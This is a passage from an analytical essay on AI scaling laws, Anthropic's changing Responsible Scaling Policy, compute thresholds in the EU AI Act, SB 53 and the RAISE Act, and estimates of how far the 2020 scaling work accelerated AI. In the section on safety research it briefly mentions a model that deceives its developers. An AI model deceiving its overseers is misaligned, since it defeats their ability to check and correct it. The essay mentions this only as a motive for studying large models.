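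An error of that size would have used up almost all of Anthropic's safety margin. The company aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that just missed triggering one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still leave it short of the danger point by a factor of 1.5. If the increase was really 5.7-fold, that factor would shrink to about 1.05.

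### What later versions dropped

Anthropic gave up the sixfold margin first. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that it could not predict a margin with confidence using its existing techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Version 2.0 of the policy removed the fixed margin but kept the fourfold trigger. It also lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

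Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined effective compute more carefully. Effective compute rose by a factor of *K* if a model performed as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with *K* times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science, but called the measurement an open research question. It had no way to convert improvements made after pretraining into effective compute, so it tracked those by counting months. The scaling law therefore covered only part of what made new models better, and reinforcement learning was making that part smaller.

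Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed, and it allows itself 30 days to do this for some internal models. Effective compute appears only in an example. If compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and progress at twice that rate would mean an 81-fold scaleup in a year.

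Anthropic also stopped promising to meet its strictest standards regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

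Anthropic, which was founded by people who had measured the compute scaling law, spent less than two and a half years using compute to decide when to test its models. It wanted to know how close a model was to a particular dangerous ability, and it could not learn that from a loss curve, even though it never found the law to be wrong.

### The thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute itself, not effective compute.

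| Law | Threshold in operations | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety test results | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
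| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish information about each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Both states count a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for such developers.

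Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The EU threshold is about 32 times that amount, and the American one about 320 times. A laboratory with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in about a month and the American one in nine or ten months.

In California and New York, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the law doesn't cover a model below it, however capable. The EU's threshold is more flexible. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must change the figure when progress in methods or hardware makes that necessary.

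The Commission's guidelines add a lower threshold. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model that can generate text, sound, images or video generally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. If a company modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission will generally presume that the change is significant, and the company may take on the duties of a developer, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. The revoked US order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, while California explicitly counts both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

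The EU has the strongest enforcement powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

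### Objections to compute as a measure of risk

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that compute thresholds may not last because new designs keep making training more efficient. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²³ at the end of 2026, little more than GPT-3 used. Developers could then build models as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023 while staying far below the threshold.

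At the same time, rising budgets push more models above the threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so, and the consolidated law of July 27 still had 10²⁵.

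Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, better methods are a reason to lower the threshold. If the aim is to watch the leading models, the threshold should rise with them. EU lawmakers chose the second aim, at least on paper. *Recital 111*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and by that definition 10²⁵ is now too low.

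Lawmakers could meet the efficiency objection by switching to effective compute, but they would lose much of the appeal of training compute, which a regulator can work out from the number of chips and the length of the run. To work out effective compute, the regulator would need each company's loss on an agreed test and an agreed curve for converting that loss into effective compute. It would not have the final loss until training was over.

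Compute spent when someone uses a model is harder to deal with. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it needs a hundred times as much and may solve a much harder problem, but its training compute is the same. For models above the threshold, defenders of thresholds can rightly reply that the figure only determines who has to run tests, and that testers can let the model reason for as long as a customer could. But a model just below the threshold can make up the difference by reasoning longer, and the threshold won't catch it unless the regulator can designate it individually, as the Commission can.

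Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Training a model of 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold of 10²⁵. But *Recital 111* includes the generation of synthetic data in the total. If a model with a trillion parameters generated all 10 trillion tokens, that alone would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the small model over the threshold. If the large model generated only a tenth of the tokens, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the small model would be under it. The computation used to train the large model doesn't count in either case. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 dealt with distillation more directly, by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

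These objections are strong against using compute as the only measure of risk, but weaker against using it as a first filter. A compute filter spares most developers any paperwork and can be applied before a model exists. The EU's version comes closest to a first filter. The American state laws have no way to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

### Did the rules depend on the 2020 paper?

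Anthropic's policy drew at least in part on the 2020 scaling-law work. In 2023 the company linked to the 2020 paper on the same page of the policy as its definition of effective compute, and the fourfold rule makes sense only if some law connects compute to performance. Anthropic credited the general idea of such policies to Paul Christiano, who had commented on drafts of the 2020 paper, and to ARC Evals, the group now called METR. Amodei then promoted the approach to governments. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (November 2023), he described testing for dangerous abilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

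The evidence that the 2020 work influenced the laws is much weaker. EU lawmakers justify their threshold in *Recital 111* by calling training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time. This justification requires only a rough correlation between compute and capabilities. The recital, *Article 51* and the US order do not mention scaling laws.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since published a closer study of the question in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The study describes how to estimate training compute from the hardware or from the number of parameters. Amodei and Hernandez had already used both kinds of estimate in 2018, and neither requires a scaling law.

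Lawmakers also could not have derived their thresholds from a scaling law, because nothing special happens to the curve at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The US government and EU negotiators settled on figures that differed by a factor of ten within six weeks of each other. Both seem to have chosen figures close to the training compute of the largest models of 2023.

They could have done this with the 2018 compute trend and a list of recent models. The trend alone would not have been enough, because it compared systems that did quite different things, such as recognizing images and playing Go, and did not show that more compute makes the same kind of system more capable. By 2023, however, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had shown this. Similar thresholds would therefore probably have become law even if OpenAI had never published its equations, as long as the models had still appeared.

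Company policies may have influenced the laws more than the scaling-law equations did. GovAI counts safety frameworks like Anthropic's among the foundations of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. California and New York mainly took from them the duty to write and publish a safety framework, which a company can do without a scaling law, as Anthropic now does.

If the paper influenced the law, it most likely did so through the American threshold. In October 2023 no publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations, so the order's general threshold applied to models that did not exist yet. Officials had to believe that such models were coming and would be different enough to justify a rule. The scaling laws gave them a good reason to believe this, though officials who had watched three generations of GPT improve already had another reason.

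## How much later large models would have come without the 2020 work

People who think the 2020 work made little difference usually say that large language models were coming anyway. Spelled out, their argument runs as follows:

1. Other researchers had already found the power law.
2. Other researchers would soon have worked out how to divide a compute budget.
3. Another company would soon have paid for a very large language model.
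4. Therefore, without the 2020 work, large language models would have arrived only a little later.

Others had the power law before 2020. In 2017 Baidu's team published one for language models, and in 2019 Rosenfeld's team published an equation in model size and data.

Others would probably have found a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data within a year or two, since Komatsuzaki had a rough one by June 2019. The rule was also less important than it seems, because OpenAI's version was wrong and the GPT-3 team followed it only loosely. A laboratory with enough chips could have built an impressive model without a rule by scaling up everything about its last model.

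The remaining question is how soon another company would have paid for a large training run. Suppose that without OpenAI's team, the allocation rule would have come 12 months later and a company willing to pay would have come forward 18 months later. If that company did not need the rule to decide, the two waits overlap and the delay is 18 months. If its executives would have begun to consider such a run only after seeing the rule, the waits add up to 30 months. In either case, we can infer very little about the length of the delay from the early discovery of the power law.

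henryaj assumes that the money depended on the equations. What is known about OpenAI and Microsoft suggests a looser connection, because Ilya Sutskever had believed in scale for years and Microsoft was mostly worried about Google. So the dispute comes down to whether, and when, somebody else would have spent the money.

### Companies were already paying for large training runs

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute, according to an estimate cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). From their own study of 123 milestone systems, Sevilla and colleagues date the start of very large training runs to late 2015, when DeepMind built the first AlphaGo and a few companies began using 10 to 100 times more compute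 than was usual. The boundary between large and ordinary models is debatable, since the team first picked out the large ones by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff to match.

The cost of training was also rising before the 2020 paper came out. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016.

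AlphaGo Zero shows that a large technology company would pay for a training run nearly the size of GPT-3's without a scaling law, if its leaders believed in the project. DeepMind's leaders believed in learning from games. They did not yet have the same faith in predicting text, and AlphaGo Zero is not evidence that they soon would. Go also offered them a clear goal and a lot of publicity, whereas text prediction had no obvious end point.

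### Did anything change around 2020?

Growth in training compute slowed in the years around the 2020 work, although it should have sped up afterwards if the work had made the whole industry spend more on training. In data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute for the ten largest models of any kind grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, more slowly than before. Compute for the ten largest language models grew faster until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models in other fields, and then slowed to about fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, still gives fivefold growth a year since 2020.

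Someone who started from GPT-3's training compute in 2020 and applied the previous decade's growth rates, between 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year, would have predicted GPT-4's compute to within a factor of about three. This is good evidence against a large, lasting acceleration of the industry's total training compute.

The trend is much weaker evidence about language models. Their growth slowed because they had started far behind and could not keep growing faster than budgets. The 2020 work may have made them catch up sooner, but the trend is a poor guide to that because it includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Epoch AI's estimate of when growth slowed is also very uncertain, running from April 2019 to December 2021, a period that includes the paper, GPT-3 and most of the early rivals.

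A one-year speed-up would be hard to detect. With compute growing fivefold a year, it would appear as a fivefold jump, which is smaller than the compute gap between LaMDA and PaLM, two models Google made public within a year of each other.

Growth on this scale has never been automatic, either. Epoch AI attributes most of the increase in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and less of it to better hardware. Its researchers tentatively suggest that laboratories were catching up with existing hardware before 2018, and that they needed large dedicated clusters for training runs beyond roughly 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 took about 30 times that amount. If they are right, somebody had to decide to build such a cluster, and few people were making those decisions, which can't be seen from a smooth trend line.

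The trend still allows a rough estimate. Microsoft released Turing-NLG in February 2020, and DeepMind's researchers put GPT-3's training compute at ten times that of earlier language models. If compute grew fivefold a year, a tenfold increase would take 17 months, and a model of GPT-3's class would have arrived in July 2021. At 9.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for notable language models since 2017, the increase would take about a year. On these assumptions, GPT-3 was 9 to 14 months ahead of the trend. This is probably an underestimate, because both growth rates come from data that include GPT-3 and the models that followed it.

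### Remmelt Ellen's estimate

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who is active in the AI safety community, made the fullest case for a long speed-up. He argues that Amodei and his collaborators removed one obstacle after another. They scaled up GPT-2, which helped OpenAI win Microsoft's investment, and that money paid for the chips that trained GPT-3. He says no other company was prepared to train Transformers on text at that scale. He therefore guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by "at least a few years".

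GPT-2 plausibly helped OpenAI secure the Microsoft deal. In Karen Hao's account, OpenAI showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019, and the demonstration swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Satya Nadella remembers that Gates still expected him to lose the money, which is compatible with Hao's account. Without GPT-2, OpenAI would have had to show Gates its work on robots and video games, which did not interest him.

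Ellen's evidence about rivals is mixed. He relies on Hao's account of Google's reluctance before ChatGPT, but PaLM partly contradicts that account. He also says that Google refrained from training on copyrighted text, which seems to conflict with Google's training of T5 in 2019 on pages scraped from the web.

The larger problem is that the estimate measures the effect of OpenAI as a whole, including Sutskever, Alec Radford, Sam Altman's fundraising and Microsoft's money, rather than the 2020 work alone. Ellen concedes that people outside the safety community did much of the work and that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of Transformers there. He also counts a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which he thinks kept OpenAI afloat after Elon Musk left. henryaj adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's preferences that Amodei and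 Paul Christiano helped invent, and calls it essential. That method was certainly important to ChatGPT, but it did not come from a scaling law.

Ellen says only that the 2020 paper was not dangerous information in itself but drew competitors' attention to scaling sooner. He doesn't estimate how much sooner. One could accept his estimate of a few years for OpenAI's effect and still think the paper accounted for a few weeks of that.

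### Other guesses

Readers who commented on Ellen's essay discussed its remarks about regulation but not its estimate. Someone else in the same debate imagined a larger change to history but estimated a smaller delay. Without Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and anyone who might have replaced them, this person thought, progress by 2025 would be perhaps six months to a year behind. They reasoned that the idea of thinking machines was already everywhere, in philosophy courses, science fiction and the chess computer Deep Blue, so these writers helped founders and funders find each other sooner but did not create the ambition to build them.

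That seems right about the ambition to build thinking machines, but it is less convincing about language models, because a company with that ambition could have spent its money on other projects, such as systems that play Go. An opponent of this estimate questions whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field, and compares the technology to solar power, which developers abandoned for decades. The comparison is a little strained, since Google was already using language models to improve its search engine and had good reason to continue.

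A piece of speculative fiction imagines a world without OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Models there reach the training compute of GPT-3.5 only in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026, about three years late, but they have nearly caught up by 2028. The writer says none of this is evidence, but the story illustrates how a delay could shrink. Chips keep improving while nobody uses them for giant language models, so when somebody finally tries, a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars and the next steps come quickly. AI researchers call such a stock of unused computing power a hardware overhang.

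If the story is right, a three-year speed-up for ChatGPT could shrink to a few months for the models of 2028. But that depends on factories producing nearly as many chips without the AI boom. Ellen objects that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more, and recent sales support this objection. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Without the boom, fewer chips would have been available for catching up, and the later models would have been delayed longer than the story implies.

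### Why a six-week delay may cost only two or three days

A delay at one company does not necessarily delay the whole field by the same amount. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

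The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, put the six-week delay into its mathematical model of AI progress. In the model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Taken at face value, it means that only 5 to 7 percent of the original delay carries through to the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

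This is probably because Anthropic keeps doing research during the delay, so it starts the postponed run with better methods. In the same model, rules that interfere with research have much larger effects. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, or twice the wait, because it applies to every new model. They still consider the delay small, and explain that researchers can keep working with an older model that is only slightly worse.

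Comparing 2020 with late 2026 shows that what matters is how good the substitutes are, and in 2020 they were poor. Even so, a model of late 2026 shouldn't be applied directly to 2020.

Rival laboratories were one kind of substitute. If a leading laboratory postpones a model, the world waits for that laboratory or the next one, whichever finishes first. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-3 by a year and a rival had been two months behind, the world would have waited two months, or 17 percent of the delay. DeepMind finished Gopher about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and a seven-month wait would have been 58 percent of the delay. DeepMind also had GPT-3's example to motivate it, so without GPT-3 the gap would have been longer and the percentage higher.

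A company that delays a training run today can learn a lot from the models it already has. But in 2020, GPT-3's most persuasive feature, few-shot learning, hardly showed in small models. More months of research on small models would have improved OpenAI's methods but would not have given Google or anyone else a reason to change direction.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that although a company ahead of the others can pull them toward safer practices more strongly, being ahead "also accelerates the field". If that happens when several companies are a few months apart, the effect was probably stronger when one company was pursuing an idea that most of its rivals doubted.

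A high percentage can still mean a short delay. If the scaling-law work brought GPT-3 forward by three months, GPT-3's earlier arrival sped up the field by at most about three months, however weak the competition was.

### Three altered histories

The table shows estimated delays to large models in three alternative histories. The ranges are judgements that nobody can check, and each is meant to have roughly an 80 percent chance of containing the true delay.

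| Change | First model of GPT-3's class (in fact mid-2020) | First ChatGPT-like product (in fact November 2022) | Models as capable as those of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI writes the paper but keeps it private | none | 0 to 1 month | 2 months earlier to 2 months later |
| The paper's safety-motivated authors are absent, but Sutskever and Radford remain | 3 to 15 months | 3 to 15 months | 1 to 6 months |
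| OpenAI has no safety-motivated staff at all | 6 to 24 months | 6 to 30 months | 2 to 12 months |

If OpenAI had kept the paper private, almost nothing would have changed. OpenAI's leaders had the results before publication and would have trained GPT-3 on the same schedule. The GPT-3 paper, four months later, contained its own graph of loss against compute, so unless OpenAI had withheld that too, outsiders would have learned the main point by the end of May. Keeping the paper private might even have helped rivals. OpenAI's faulty rule may have encouraged DeepMind to make Gopher too large, and without it DeepMind might have used its compute better from the start. But DeepMind's researchers might also have taken longer to look for the right rule without a published one to test.

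In the second case, OpenAI would have lacked Amodei and also Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, whose motives are less certain. The range starts at three months because Sutskever, Altman and Microsoft would still have had their own reasons to go ahead. But without Amodei, the colleagues who preferred smaller steps might have prevailed, and OpenAI might have spent another year on intermediate models. The upper limit is 15 months because, on the existing trend, some company would probably have reached GPT-3's compute by the summer of 2021.

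The last change removes people who had nothing to do with the 2020 paper, and it weakens the substitutes too. Without safety staff at OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving would not have brought OpenAI's case for scaling to DeepMind. Christiano would not have worked at OpenAI on learning from human preferences, so a conversational product might have taken longer even after the underlying model existed. It is also no longer safe to assume that other companies' models would have grown as they did before 2020. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, for example, was an enlarged version of GPT-2's design, and Amodei had helped to scale up GPT-2.

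Budgets give a rough ceiling on the delay in this case. Suppose the most any other company would have paid for a language model in 2020 was a tenth of GPT-3's cost, and that this limit then rose 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for the most expensive runs. It would have reached GPT-3's full cost after 2.6 years. If computing per dollar also doubled every two and a half years, as in the simplified version of Ajeya Cotra's forecast, the company could have bought as much computing as GPT-3 used after two years. A more cautious company would have taken longer, but it would have had to be very cautious, given what Google had spent on Meena by January 2020.

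Ellen's estimate of a few years is longer than most of the delays in the table, which is reasonable because he is asking about a world without OpenAI. A delay that long is possible, but only if Sutskever and Radford had not found similar backing elsewhere and Google had kept treating language models as one project among many until 2025 or later.

The delays in the last column are shorter because chips would have kept improving in the meantime. The delays are still above zero because a later boom would have meant fewer chips and less practice building large clusters.

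### Dividing the credit

Some of the disagreement arises because one side is thinking of counterfactual impact and the other of shared credit. A standard way to share credit is the Shapley value, which divides the whole result among the contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose that GPT-3 brought the field forward by 12 months, and that it needed Microsoft's chips and at least one forceful advocate of scale, either Amodei or Sutskever. Microsoft's counterfactual impact is then 12 months, because the whole gain would be lost without its chips. Amodei and Sutskever each have a counterfactual impact of zero, because if either had been absent, the other would still have argued for scale.

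The three could join in six orders. Microsoft completes the group the project needs in four of them, those in which at least one advocate has already joined. Amodei completes it only when he joins immediately after Microsoft and before Sutskever, and Sutskever only when he joins immediately after Microsoft and before Amodei. The Shapley values are therefore 8 months for Microsoft and 2 months each for Amodei and Sutskever. If the project had needed all three, each would have had a Shapley value of 4 months and a counterfactual impact of 12 months. The counterfactual impacts would have added up to 36 months, although the total speed-up was 12.

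A critic who says that Amodei helped start the race and a defender who says it would have started without him may agree on every fact. For someone deciding in 2019 whether to join the project or publish its results, the counterfactual is the right thing to estimate, because it describes what the decision would change. But it is a poor measure of responsibility, because if several people could each have started the race without the others, by that measure none of them is responsible.

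## Whether the benefits for safety outweighed the speed-up

Anyone who joined the scaling-law project in 2019 to make AI safer was, in effect, accepting some speed-up in AI progress in exchange for better foresight. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and the obvious one is how much each changes the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI, in percentage points.

### A break-even test

By that measure, the work was worth it if

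risk removed by better foresight > months of speed-up × risk removed by one more month of preparation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work brought dangerous AI forward by six months, and that each month of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The speed-up then raised the risk by 6 × 0.1, or 0.6 points. The work was worth it only if everything people did because they could see stronger models coming, including research and rules, lowered the risk by more than that, for example from 10 percent to below 9.4 percent.

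The speed-up matters to the extent that it makes dangerous systems arrive earlier. It may bring them forward by far fewer months than it did GPT-3, because some of the early lead probably disappears over time.

The value of a month is much harder to estimate. Before GPT-4 came out, Paul Christiano guessed that a year of acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point, or less than about 0.08 points a month. The table compares his guess with some hypothetical cases.

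| Assumption | Risk removed by one more month | Benefit needed after a 1-month speed-up | Benefit needed after a 6-month speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk is 1%, and another year removes a tenth of it | 0.008 points | 0.008 points | 0.05 points |
| Christiano's guess | under 0.08 | under 0.08 | under 0.5 |
| The example above | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total risk is 20%, and another year removes a quarter of it | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2.5 |

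The required benefit varies about fiftyfold with the value of a month and only sixfold with the length of the speed-up. But a high value for a month doesn't condemn the work. Someone who thinks that preparation achieves a lot should also think that well-informed preparation achieves a lot, which raises the left side of the test too. Dividing both sides by the value of a month gives

months of preparation that the foresight was worth > months of speed-up

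In this form, the comparison does not depend on the overall level of risk. If dangerous AI was ten years away in 2020, a six-month speed-up took away 5 percent of the time available, so the foresight had to make a decade of preparation about 5 percent more effective to offset it. If the foresight helped during only three of those years, it had to make preparation in those years about 17 percent more effective. Whether the benefits outweighed the speed-up therefore depends mostly on what people did with the foresight.

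Five percent may be harder to reach than it sounds, because there are few known cases of a forecast changing a safety decision, and governments would probably have adopted compute thresholds anyway. Defenders of the work have to rely largely on choices that leave little evidence, such as a researcher's decision to study language models instead of programs that play games.

The test also assumes that the speed-up leaves the remaining months as useful as before. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted this in a 2023 exchange with Christiano about ChatGPT. He worried less about the lost weeks than about more companies joining the race, and thought regulation would be much harder once Microsoft and Google were competing. Another reader replied that very large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If Habryka was right, and the race made a decade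 of preparation 5 percent less effective, that alone did as much harm as a six-month speed-up.

### Which acts did good and which did harm

The costs and benefits came largely from different acts. The entries below are judgements, based on what followed each act.

| Act | Effect on the pace of AI | Benefit for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu's study and the 2019 papers | very small, since no known large training run followed | very small, since few people drew conclusions about risk |
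| Using the law inside OpenAI to argue for GPT-3 | possibly several months | stronger models to study |
| Publishing the 2020 paper | a month at most | a public source for forecasts |
| Using the law to win over investors | uncertain, and hard to separate from other reasons to invest | money for Anthropic's safety research |
| Forecasting GPT-4's loss | some, because it avoids wasted training runs | no known change to a safety decision |
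| Compute thresholds | little or none | earlier notice and testing of some models |

Crediting the 2020 authors with public forecasts therefore doesn't require defending GPT-3, and any blame for the race should rest mainly on what they did inside OpenAI. In practice, the forecasts are hard to separate from the work inside OpenAI because the same people did both within a few months.

### Would waiting have caused a sudden jump?

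In OpenAI's early years, its staff often defended fast progress by pointing to the hardware overhang, the unused computing power that would let a latecomer scale up before anyone else could react. People use the term to mean different things. In *Taboo compute overhang*, one participant suggests defining an overhang by how much the largest training runs could quickly grow, and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom originally used the idea for what might happen after someone has built general AI.

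Christiano (January 2023) made a version of the argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which defends his own work on RLHF, the training of models from human feedback. He wrote that anyone who slows the growth of training runs should expect faster growth later, starting from a lower level of spending. He would much rather the first transformative AI came from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one.

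Suppose a company can quickly raise at most $100 billion. Starting from a $1 billion training run, it can increase its spending a hundredfold, which cuts the loss by 21 percent under the 2020 compute law. Starting from $10 billion, it can increase its spending only tenfold, which cuts the loss by 11 percent and so leaves less room for a surprisingly large improvement.

Christiano did not think this justified OpenAI's pace. In a separate comment, also from before GPT-4's release, he called the overhang effect real in hindsight and guessed that it mattered more than all the extra research that safety researchers of about 2017 would have done with more time. But he still thought OpenAI's staff had been wrong to rely on the argument, probably in part because they wanted to believe it. When a reader asked how both could be true, he explained that faster progress had downsides that outweighed the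 overhang effect, such as leaving the safety community less time to grow.

Remmelt Ellen answers that demand for chips increases the supply. Microsoft built more data centers for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production to fill them. He adds that someone racing recklessly could give the same excuse.

Sam Altman is the critics' favorite example. In February 2023 he publicly cited a smaller overhang as a reason to want general AI soon, and he later sought enormous sums to make more chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objects that cheaper computing "speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding". *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls his excuse hollow for the same reason. This is a fair criticism of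 Altman, but his inconsistency doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong.

Ellen's reply weakens the argument but doesn't reverse it. Suppose that without early scaling, the largest training run would use 1 percent of the chips a determined company could buy, which leaves room for a hundredfold jump. Early scaling makes the largest run ten times bigger, and the resulting demand triples the supply of chips. The possible jump is now only thirtyfold, but it ends at three times as much computing power. Whether this is safer depends on which is more dangerous, the suddenness of the jump or the strength of the system at the end of it.

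The supply effect was probably small in 2020 and large from 2023, when sales of AI chips soared. So the overhang argument is a better defense of GPT-3 than of the spending that followed ChatGPT.

### Did safety researchers need stronger models?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest case that the safety benefits outweighed the speed-up. Some of the worst problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also fail on small models, including Geoffrey Irving's debate method and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

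Anthropic acknowledges that research on the strongest models may speed up the release of dangerous technology, but says that if careful researchers hold back too much, they will only ever study models far behind the best.

The same reasoning influenced GPT-3. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei says that the "whole reason" for scaling up the models was that smaller ones were not smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah adds that the safety team did the scaling work partly because forecasts would help people take safety seriously. These are later recollections, and Amodei surely had other reasons too, but they match what he told Karen Hao in 2019.

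Critics reply that strong models would have come anyway, after more time to prepare. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* offers the defense that hardly anyone before 2020 was preparing for powerful AI in the form of language models, so the value of the earlier safety work is questionable. If most useful research happens in the last few years before general AI, when its form is clear, losing some of the earlier years does little harm.

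Researchers gain time with strong models only if the scaling work brings those models forward by more than it brings forward dangerous systems. Suppose it brings models like GPT-3 forward by 12 months and dangerous systems by only 4. Researchers lose 12 months of work with weaker models but gain 8 months of work with models like GPT-3 before dangerous systems arrive. They benefit overall if a month with the stronger models is more than 1.5 times as useful as a month with the weaker ones. But if dangerous systems also arrive 12 months earlier, researchers gain no time with strong models and still lose the 12 months with weaker ones.

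Some evidence suggests that GPT-3 was too weak to be of much use to safety researchers. Christiano wrote in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. He was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most research that built on RLHF also worked poorly on GPT-3 itself, so he could have studied methods that work at smaller scale while waiting for better models. He considered this the best argument that his own work had not mattered much.

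Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment, the task of making an AI care about what its designers want, requires serial effort. If each step depends on the last, a large group of researchers can't do ten years of work in two, even with excellent models to study. On this view, the quiet years before GPT-3 were valuable even though few people used them well.

### A small part of one field and a large part of another

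The argument that safety researchers can do little harm starts from their small numbers. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held in spring 2021, Christiano said that even if he spent all his time advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, but that he was a much larger part of the work people would miss if the field moved faster. He was therefore fairly comfortable with the side effects of his research, provided that the safety work helped at all.

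Someone in a later debate about secrecy made a rough estimate of this tradeoff. If there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and they are equally good, moving all the safety researchers to capabilities would speed up capabilities progress by less than 10 percent. The estimate assumed that if the safety researchers instead stopped publishing, their work would go half as fast.

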